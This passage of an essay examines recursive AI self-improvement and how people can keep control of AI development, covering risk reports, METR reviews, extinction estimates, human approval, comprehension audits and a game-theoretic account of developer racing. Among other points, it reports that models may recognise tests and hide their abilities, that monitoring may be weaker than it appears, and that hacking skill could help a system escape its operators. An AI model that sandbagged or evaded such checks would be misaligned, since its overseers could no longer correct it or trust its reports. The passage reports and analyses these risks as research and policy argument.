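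Narayanan therefore expects people to remain a bottleneck, doing the work that is too hard to specify as a task. He calls this bottleneck a good thing and essential for remaining in control. He thinks the balance could break if the loop closed fully, and that fully closed loops are a more important and more tractable target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of compute a company uses. Narayanan, perhaps the best-known sceptic about superintelligence, thus agrees with supporters of human control that people should keep a place in the process, and he is more confident than most of them that people will.

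### The charge of marketing

Some critics think the companies warn about self-improvement because the warnings are good for business. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of a slowdown, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says that he doesn't think the call was genuine and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to "keep going full speed ahead". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

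Giansiracusa also rejects the warning itself. He sees no cause for concern in Anthropic's evidence, which he thinks shows that AI helps programmers, not that it has made "a great leap".

In *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026), the media scholar David Karpf argues that AI is real but that the promised AI future is vaporware, a product that a company advertises and never delivers. Until about 2022, people tended to use "machine learning" for what computers could already do and "artificial intelligence" for what they couldn't. Now "AI" covers spam filters, the latest models and systems that exist only in forecasts. Karpf thinks this is useful for the industry, because a company can point to the success of what it sells today as if it were evidence for what it promises.

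METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and the timing does look convenient. Salvaggio stresses that Anthropic commissioned the work and that METR has close ties to the industry. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) gives the same warning about Anthropic's incentives but concludes that a crude form of self-improvement has begun.

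But a self-serving warning can still be true. Turing and Good worried about controlling intelligent machines decades before anyone could sell shares in an AI company. The charge of self-interest matters most when a company is the only source for a number, such as the share of its code that AI writes. It has little force against the theoretical argument, which anyone can check.

A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to tell investors that its products are powerful, and at least as strong a reason to tell them that its products are safe. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its financial interests should also discount its statements that present risks are low.

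### Judgements of present risk

Official assessments broadly agree that today's systems could not cause a permanent loss of control. The February 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* gives no date or probability, but its tone is more worried. It describes behaviour that undermines control as both a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. For example, some models can detect when they are being tested and may hide what they can do. Developers also use AI to carry out safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to understand the system they rely on for information. It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that some of the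 present danger comes from failing to use those methods rather than from unsolved scientific problems.

Anthropic's own assessment of the risk became slightly more pessimistic during 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to its summary, Anthropic kept the rating for risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests could no longer distinguish between models.

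One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic reaches this judgement by combining its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their alignment. Each of these alone leads it only to "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

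Four such pieces of evidence can add up to "very unlikely" if they are independent, but to much less if one mistake affects several of them, as with Bowkis and colleagues' ten papers that share an assumption. Underestimating how often models recognise tests could be such a mistake, since models that recognise them might have behaved well in the earlier experience as well as in the latest tests. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

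METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

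The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. The company redacted nothing, and METR says its own conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review.

The reason METR gives matters more than the rating. A system might cause no catastrophe because it can't, because it has no inclination to, or because people would stop it. If developers had good evidence of a safe inclination or effective safeguards, they could have some hope that these would carry over to a stronger model, but a lack of capability can't carry over, because the next model is meant to be more capable. METR's agreement that risk is low is therefore reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it offers hardly any reassurance about those of 2027.

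It is also getting harder to tell how long the reassurance will last. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to reveal one (*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The model still misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

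By November, METR had seen much more of Anthropic's internal evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that METR was finding these capabilities increasingly hard to measure.

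### The stated chances of extinction

Some of the people who build these systems are far more alarmed than the official ratings suggest. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

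Hubinger's figure is not unusual in the field. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Amodei's includes disasters short of extinction, and only Hubinger's has a deadline. "Doom" also often includes catastrophes caused by people who use AI to make weapons, as well as those caused by AI systems that escape control.

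There are no past cases from which to calculate the probability that loss of control of AI will lead to human extinction, so forecasters usually multiply their judgements about a chain of events, explicitly or not. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that people would then lose control of it, and a 40% chance that extinction would follow. The result is 10%. If all three judgements were 30%, the result would be below 3%, and if they were all 70%, it would be 34%. Reasonable people could hold any of these views, so the final figure depends heavily on the forecaster's general outlook and has very little precision.

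Axios similarly reports that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That makes the number a poor measurement, but it doesn't make the risk acceptable. Most people would refuse to board an aircraft if its chief engineer were this unsure of its safety. Hubinger's statement that there is no plan is in some ways more informative than the number, because he is in a good position to know.

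Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, gave no probability but wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of ...". He and Narayanan could both be right, since Narayanan's optimism depends on people staying in the process.

A 10% risk of extinction over ten years is also consistent with the view that catastrophe is probably not near, since it leaves up to a 90% chance that extinction will not happen within the decade. Hubinger and many of his critics may disagree more about how much a 10% chance should matter than about which outcome is likely.

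### The record of earlier forecasts

When experts disagree, one can compare their past forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, though Todd says that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

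Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most and was still too cautious on several questions:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
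| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", and Todd had given it a 7% chance of coming true by the end of 2027.

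Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for most other tests were also fairly close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. That miss is worrying because hacking is one of the skills a system would need to escape its operators' control.

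This record is strong evidence against confident claims that AI will lack some ability for many years, but it bears less on the other forms of scepticism. Most of the forecasts Todd scored were about test results and revenue, and none was about whether people would keep control. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he finds none. So far, capabilities have grown faster than most people expected, while their effects on the wider economy have been about as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The danger from self-improvement depends more on the capabilities, since it could arise inside a few companies before the rest of the economy had changed much.

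### Whether a distant date is a reason to wait

Even if the critics are right that loss of control is probably many years away, whether it is safe to delay work on safeguards depends on how long they take to build and on the chance that the danger comes early. Suppose a safeguard takes five years to build, and there is a 10% chance that people will need it within five years and a 20% chance within eight. Starting today leaves a 10% chance of finishing too late, and waiting three years doubles that to 20%, even if the most likely date for loss of control is 20 years away.

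Safeguards seem to take a long time to develop. Soares and colleagues described the problem of building a system that accepts shutdown in 2015, and nobody has a general solution. Even the methods for judging the risk from outside are new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By November METR had much better access to Anthropic, but it still couldn't publish most of its important evidence. Several generations of models appeared in the meantime.

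Waiting has some advantages, though, because people who prepare early have to guess what the dangerous systems will look like, and some of their work will turn out to be useless. Much of the older theory of control concerned agents that maximise a precisely defined goal, which today's models don't closely resemble. Early preparation can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse, for example by concentrating AI in a few hands.

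That objection is a good one against expensive or irreversible measures, and it gets stronger the further off the danger is. Halting all frontier training today would be hard to justify to someone who believed the danger was 20 years away. The objection has little force against independent testing, better monitoring, or keeping enough trained people to understand the research. These measures are also useful against ordinary accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour audits, monitoring and research that reduces uncertainty.

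One could also prepare the expensive measures now and use them only after a clear warning, but the warning would have to come early enough. An obvious signal would be a rise in the top level of Anthropic's automation scale, which stood at zero in September. If that rise came only a year before a company could close the loop, a safeguard that took five years to build would already have to be four years along.

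## Control inside a developer: which decisions people would have to keep

A developer can prohibit its AI systems from making certain decisions, a safeguard that requires no scientific advance. As of November 2026, people at the leading companies still made the most important decisions. But as AI agents take over more of the research, people can formally keep a decision while the system that prepares it largely determines the outcome.

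### The decisions, stage by stage

Development starts with choosing what to research. An AI system can suggest projects without threatening human control, provided that people know what each project is for and can reject it. Choosing from ten proposals a model wrote gives people less control than it seems to, because the model's list has already excluded other options. People would also have to approve major changes of direction, because goals change during the work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested soon gave up their most ambitious aims, so a person who approves only the starting question may end up with research into something else.

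The decision to start a large training run is probably the easiest for people to keep. Such runs are rare and expensive and can take months, so a few days of deliberation add little delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes a proposal by Dario Amodei that companies should have to complete a risk assessment whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. To approve a run properly, people need to know what has changed since the last one, what behaviour the training will reward, and which parts of the plan an AI system designed. Mistakes can be hard to correct. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that removing a flaw from a trained model can mean training it again. The flaw may also go unnoticed. Developers keep improving a model after the main run, in steps that may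 each seem too small to review, so a company would need a rule that counts their combined effect.

Test results inform all the later decisions, so an AI system that produces them has a lot of influence even if it never approves anything. Human control at this stage means people decide beforehand which results would stop the model from going further, and look at some of the underlying evidence themselves. If they wait until the results are in, someone can usually find a reason to discount a bad one. A capable model would be good at finding such reasons, and people already tend to defer to AI advice.

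Permission for internal use may matter most, since it lets a new system work on its successor. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they decide to widen internal use, where they rely on AI in high-stakes research decisions, and what has gone wrong. Governments could also require independent evaluation before internal use begins. For some tests and uses, Chan and colleagues suggest isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection, so that a system is still contained if it turns out to be untrustworthy. But a research agent is much more useful with access to the company's code and chips, so staff will want to connect it, and that connection would need its own approval.

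The computing power available to a model determines how many copies of it can run and how many experiments they can do. Control means that a person sets the limit, and that the model cannot raise it or borrow from another system's allowance. Luuk recommends dividing sensitive tasks so that no single person or system can complete one alone, and adding mandatory delays and staged approvals. In Luuk's simulation of digital work, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed a slow authorisation. The intelligent agent wasted little time on dead ends, so waiting for permission took up a larger share of its time. This result assumes that the agent cannot get round the approval, which is harder to guarantee in software than in a laboratory. Luuk also warns that companies have a commercial incentive to remove approvals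 that slow them down.

People need both the authority and a practical way to stop a system. In the OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, people noticed the problem within minutes, but the run went on for hours. A company could let many more people stop a run than start one, because an unnecessary pause usually does much less harm than a dangerous delay. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads, which would make it easier to do so without shutting down everything else.

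Reversing a change is harder, because other work may already depend on it. The insecure instruction in Roesner and Kohno's experiment survived after they removed the tasks that had produced it. To be able to reverse a change, a company would have to keep earlier models, records of how it trained them, and enough staff who can work without the newest system.

### One reliable check or several

Keeping people involved at all these stages is expensive, so a developer might prefer to rely on one very good check. Simple arithmetic favours several. Suppose that three checks each miss 10% of serious faults. If they are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

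0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

A single check would have to miss a hundred times fewer faults than any one of these to do as well as they do together, and it would be hard to establish that it did. Suppose a company tests its checks by planting faults for them to find. If a check catches 29 in a row, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of faults. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than 0.1%, the company would need it to catch about 3,000 in a row.

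As with checks on a successor, the benefit depends on independence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and the other nine add no protection beyond the first.

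Checks inside a company probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that something disables all three checks 2% of the time, and that otherwise they work independently. The share of faults that gets through is then:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

This is 21 times as high as before, and the shared cause accounts for about 95% of it. Improving the individual checks now hardly helps:

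| Arrangement | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks, each missing 10% | 0.1% |
| The same three, with a shared cause that disables them 2% of the time | 2.1% |
| As above, but each check misses only 5% | 2.0% |
| As above, with each check missing 10% and a fourth of the same kind | 2.0% |
| Three checks, with the shared cause reduced to 1% | 1.1% |
| Three checks with the 2% shared cause, and a fourth that misses 30% but is fully independent | 0.6% |

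A poor check is worth more than a good one if it fails for different reasons from the other checks in use and the good one does not. Dung and Mai likewise argue that research should often favour techniques that fail independently over more reliable ones that fail together. They compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes but also differ considerably.

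Shared blind spots in AI checkers can make several checks fail together, but so can conditions inside a company. A launch deadline can rush every reviewer at once. One executive may control the budgets of all the teams that could object, or several committees may read the same AI-written summary. Reviewers who report to different people and examine the evidence separately would be less exposed to these problems, and at least one of them should work outside the company.

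So the calculation doesn't support adding an approval at every stage regardless of the evidence behind it. Four approvals based on the same report amount to little more than a single check, and two independent reviews may protect the company better.

But the calculation also wrongly assumes that any of the checks can catch a fault before it does harm. A review before release comes too late for harm that a model does during internal use, and a good test result doesn't show that anyone can stop the model later. People therefore need to keep any decision where a mistake could do serious harm before the next check or would be hard to reverse. That covers large training runs, internal use, major increases in access or computing power, and any weakening of the ability to stop a system. They could delegate most routine research choices and inspect a sample. "Control at every level" is a reasonable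 demand if it means that people can intervene at each stage, but requiring them to approve everything would go too far.

### Approval without understanding

Even a well-placed approval is of little use if the person giving it doesn't understand what they are approving. According to Anthropic's figures for August 2026, AI "leads" 26% of research and development, meaning that a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. *Comprehension Audits* notes that this definition does not require the person to understand the results.

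The paper also examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations for signs of declining attention. People still reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, much as in early 2024. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per line of code, and for changes that showed signs of AI use the rate had fallen to 36% of its earlier level. This is only suggestive, because comments are a crude measure of understanding and the leading companies do most of their work in private. The paper cites more direct evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and on average were not much faster.

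The proposed remedy is to audit the people who do the research. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and calls in those responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a thesis defence, they explain what they did, why, and how it could fail. They may not use AI to produce their answers. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no one has to know everything. They do not have to explain a model's inner workings any better than the field as a whole can.

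If a team fails an audit, the company must pause any release that depends on the team's work, including internal use, until someone has fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected systems. Staff can appeal, and the auditors' findings may not count against anyone's performance review, because the audits are meant to find gaps rather than assign blame.

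Auditors would examine only a sample. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance falls to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at revealing a general loss of understanding, but they would probably miss one dangerous project among thousands, so a developer would still need other checks on its riskiest work.

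Nobody has tried the idea at a leading company. The paper estimates that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting setup. That is fairly little time, but it excludes the larger amount staff would have to spend understanding their work well enough to pass. Two companies have accepted part of the arrangement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Neither company has agreed to let the evaluators test how well its staff understand their work.

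### Human review as a bottleneck

The commercial objection is that understanding the work takes time, so a company that insisted on full human understanding might fall behind one that didn't. Anthropic expects human review to hold back AI development if people cannot keep up with the code Claude writes.

The most important decisions are few, which partly relieves the bottleneck of human review. A company that starts a handful of large training runs a year has time for people to think about each one. Reviewers would still have to look at some of the routine work, because people who never see it will struggle to judge the important decisions, but they can sample it, as auditors do, instead of reading every line.

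Another answer is to make people better at the work. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster, both at Meta, propose that developers build AI to do research with people instead of replacing them. People and AI systems would share every stage, including choosing problems, designing tests, running experiments, analysing errors and developing safety methods. They point out that AI became good at coding partly because companies worked hard to improve that skill. Companies could similarly create benchmarks and training data for research collaboration, and people would learn from the AI as it improved.

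Weston and Foerster think this approach would be safer, because people could steer the research at each step, and faster, because people's strengths would complement those of AI in the search for major new methods. The safety argument is fairly convincing, provided that people actually follow the work. The speed argument may not last, because Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and once it has, waiting for a human colleague will slow the research down. They offer no experiment comparing joint research with automated research. But a model trained to explain its work and teach its colleagues would make human review easier, which is useful whether or not joint research is the fastest kind.

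Some delay may also be worth accepting for its own sake, as Narayanan's and Luuk's arguments suggest.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is now trying out a deliberate delay. Under a commitment that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The commitment doesn't rule out using the new model for other work during those two weeks, or using older models for capabilities research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. (Anthropic has also delayed its next training run, which is a separate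 measure.)

Häggström, a longtime writer on AI risk, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. If people lose control after six more generations of models, he calculates, six 14-day waits will have delayed that by 84 days at most. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, calls the delay "non-negligible". His group's model predicts that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the acceleration, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it applied to every small improvement in a model.

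These figures show how much time the wait gives people, but its value for control depends more on how they use that time. Two weeks is enough to run many tests and let outsiders see the results. The wait achieves little if the company puts the model to work on day 15 regardless of those results. The commitment that Häggström quotes sets no standard the model must meet by then. Anthropic also seems free to judge for itself whether a model advances the frontier, so a series of modest updates might never trigger a wait.

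One advantage of a fixed wait is that it matters more as development speeds up. If each generation otherwise takes 90 days, adding 14 makes the cycle about 16% longer. If automation cuts the rest of the cycle to 14 days, the same wait doubles it. The wait also sets a minimum time for each round of self-improvement, which, under Ord's argument, prevents the rounds from getting ever shorter. But the company would be most tempted to abandon the experiment when development is fastest.

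### Plans to hand the work over

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper argues that developers do not intend to keep people closely involved. She writes that OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do most of the work of building better AI, while people read the results, review AI-written reports and try to check that the systems are still doing what they should. People don't have enough attention to follow all the AI agents involved. An AI might report that two years of work had been done in two weeks, and nobody would be sure they could trust it. Piper thinks the public would try to stop this if they knew about it.

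Her title goes further than the companies' statements. OpenAI describes its planned automated researcher as working under human supervision. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. But a company can call people supervisors even if they only read reports, and Piper is right that this would leave them little control. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a final step of AI adoption at which Claude starts most of the agents itself and people "monitor by exception". According to *Comprehension Audits*, he wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was moving towards that step, and none of the last steps he listed includes a check on whether anyone understands the work.

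Piper's argument shows that companies may not keep these decisions voluntarily, but not that they are unable to. A developer that meant its promises of supervision could publish a list of the decisions it will not delegate and let an outsider check whether it follows the list.

### Whether people should keep control for good

Some people at the companies doubt that humans should keep control permanently. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that a number of Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. They reason that if AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person could, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people ought to drive much less once statistics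 show the cars are safer.

Leaders of Anthropic's rivals object. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But people outside Anthropic also believe that AI will take over more decisions. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience that the industry has largely accepted this future because people think it is inevitable, even if they don't think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

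Amodei says Mills's article misrepresents him. In a reply quoted by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He also said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Mills does note Amodei's view that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions, even where AI would decide better.

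The comparison with cars is a good argument for delegating some decisions. Cars make the same kinds of journey millions of times, anyone can count the crashes, and a regulator can take a bad model off the road. If an AI system builds up a similar record at finding bugs or scheduling experiments, people have little reason to approve each decision. Building a more capable successor is different because each successor is new, the worst failures may not appear in any earlier record, and people may be unable to withdraw a bad one.

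People can also delegate a decision without giving up the power to take it back. They could let a system make nearly all the choices in AI research while keeping the ability to stop it, and give up that ability much later or never. *Comprehension Audits* similarly argues that human oversight should remain until developers can make a strong case that a system is safe without it. Somebody has to judge that case, and if people have already lost the expertise, they will have to rely on the system's own account of whether it deserves their trust.

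If the system did deserve control, people who kept it for themselves might overrule good decisions and delay cures and other benefits. That is a reason to revisit the limits as evidence accumulates, and to relax them first where mistakes are easy to reverse. Choosing what the research is for is a separate matter, because being better at AI research doesn't entitle a system to decide what people should want from it. Nor does it entitle a single company to make that choice, or to declare on everyone's behalf that its own system is ready to work without human control.

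## Control among competing developers and states

A developer can keep every important decision in human hands while a rival leaves the same decisions to its models. If the rival then loses control of a system, the careful developer suffers along with everyone else, and may already have lost customers to the rival. The benefit of one party's caution depends on how dangerous self-improvement is and how much danger a second project adds to the first.

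### Conitzer's game

Conitzer explores this with a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, and each project that goes ahead does an expected damage of *d* to both players. (Conitzer writes *r* for the damage, a letter that also stands for the returns to research effort.) If both start, each suffers 2*d*. One player's results are:

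| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2*d* | 1 − *d* |
| Hold back | −*d* | 0 |

In both columns, starting beats holding back by 1 − *d*, so if *d* is below 1, each player does best to start whatever the rival does. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*d*, which is worse than the zero from joint restraint when *d* is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *d* is between 1/2 and 1. At *d* = 3/4, for example, each player loses 1/2 when both start, and would lose nothing if both held back.

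The players face no dilemma outside that range. Below 1/2, both players gain even if both start. Above 1, a project hurts the player who starts it more than it helps, so a player who understands the danger won't start one even if the rival does.

The game changes if a second project adds no risk. That would be so if self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, no matter who starts it. The damage is then *d* whether one player starts or both do:

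| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − *d* | 1 − *d* |
| Hold back | −*d* | 0 |

If the rival starts, a player does better to start too, because the danger exists anyway and starting at least brings the benefit. If the rival holds back and *d* is above 1, a player does better to hold back. The game then has two stable outcomes, and both players prefer the one in which nobody starts. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt or an assurance game. (If *d* is below 1, both players start and both gain.)

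Conitzer imagines two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. One candle in either half could burn down the whole building, so nobody living there alone would light one. But a tenant whose neighbour lights candles every night gains no safety by not lighting any. Conitzer thinks people could reach this absurd position through habit. Small candles had never done any harm, so the neighbours kept lighting candles when the shops began to sell only large ones. AI companies likewise got used to pushing ahead while their models were weak.

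The truth probably lies between the two versions, in Conitzer's view. The same algebra covers a case in which the second project adds half as much risk as the first:

| Expected damage *d* | Risks add up fully | Second project adds half | Second project adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting |
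| 2/3 to 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both gain by starting |
| 1 to 2 | Each holds back anyway | Assurance game | Assurance game |
| Above 2 | Each holds back anyway | Each holds back anyway | Assurance game |

Someone who thinks self-improvement is dangerous enough to be a bad bet even for a company with no rivals should not expect a Prisoner's Dilemma in any of these versions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), like many people, calls the race a classic Prisoner's Dilemma.

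### What each version implies for agreements

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, trust isn't enough to prevent cheating, because a player who is certain that the rival will hold back still gains by cheating. At *d* = 3/4 the gain is 1/4, so the expected penalty for breaking an agreement has to be larger than that. If the penalty equals the whole benefit of the project, inspectors would need to catch more than one cheat in four.

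An assurance game needs no penalty, but each player has to be confident enough that the other will hold back. If *d* = 3/2 and a second project adds no risk, a player who starts loses 1/2 whatever the rival does. A player who holds back loses nothing if the rival also holds back and 3/2 if the rival starts. Holding back is therefore better if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. In general, the required probability is 1/*d*, so it falls as the danger grows, and at *d* = 3 it is one-third. Open inspections and early warning of problems could give players enough confidence.

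Extra players make assurance harder, because any one of them can cause all of the damage. If a company has ten rivals and each is independently 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all ten hold back is only 60%, below the two-thirds the company needs at *d* = 3/2.

The versions also differ in how much one developer's restraint helps. If each project adds its own risk to the total, a developer that holds back removes its project's share of the danger but puts itself at a disadvantage. If the risks don't add up this way, holding back protects nobody when a rival goes ahead.

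The game assumes that both players know *d*. They might instead disagree, with one believing it is 1/4 and the other 3/2. If a second project adds no risk, the confident player then starts regardless, and the worried player does best to start as well. Shared evidence about the danger may therefore matter as much as inspections. The game also leaves out everyone except the players. Two companies might both gain from starting even though the public, which bears most of the damage, would lose. An agreement between the companies wouldn't help the public then, so a government would have to step in.

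### Offers and petitions

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, an offer that suits an assurance game. It argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front.

Employees of the leading companies took up the idea on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warns of a real risk that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It says competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The letter asks the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask anyone to slow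 down now.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, and the blogger Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Fortune (2026) lists signatories including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list from the first day that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier*.

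Support was uneven. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. xAI was absent. The signatures are good evidence that many senior people want the option of a slowdown, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. In an assurance game, one missing company could stop the others from holding back.

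Nate Soares, lead author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, complained that the letter plays down the danger. If experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, it would close immediately. Mowshowitz shares some of his frustration but defends the vague wording because it let people sign despite disagreeing about how large the risk is and whether it is time to act. Vague wording seems acceptable in a request to prepare tools, but an agreement to use them would need a common view of what counts as dangerous.

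### Steps that companies took alone

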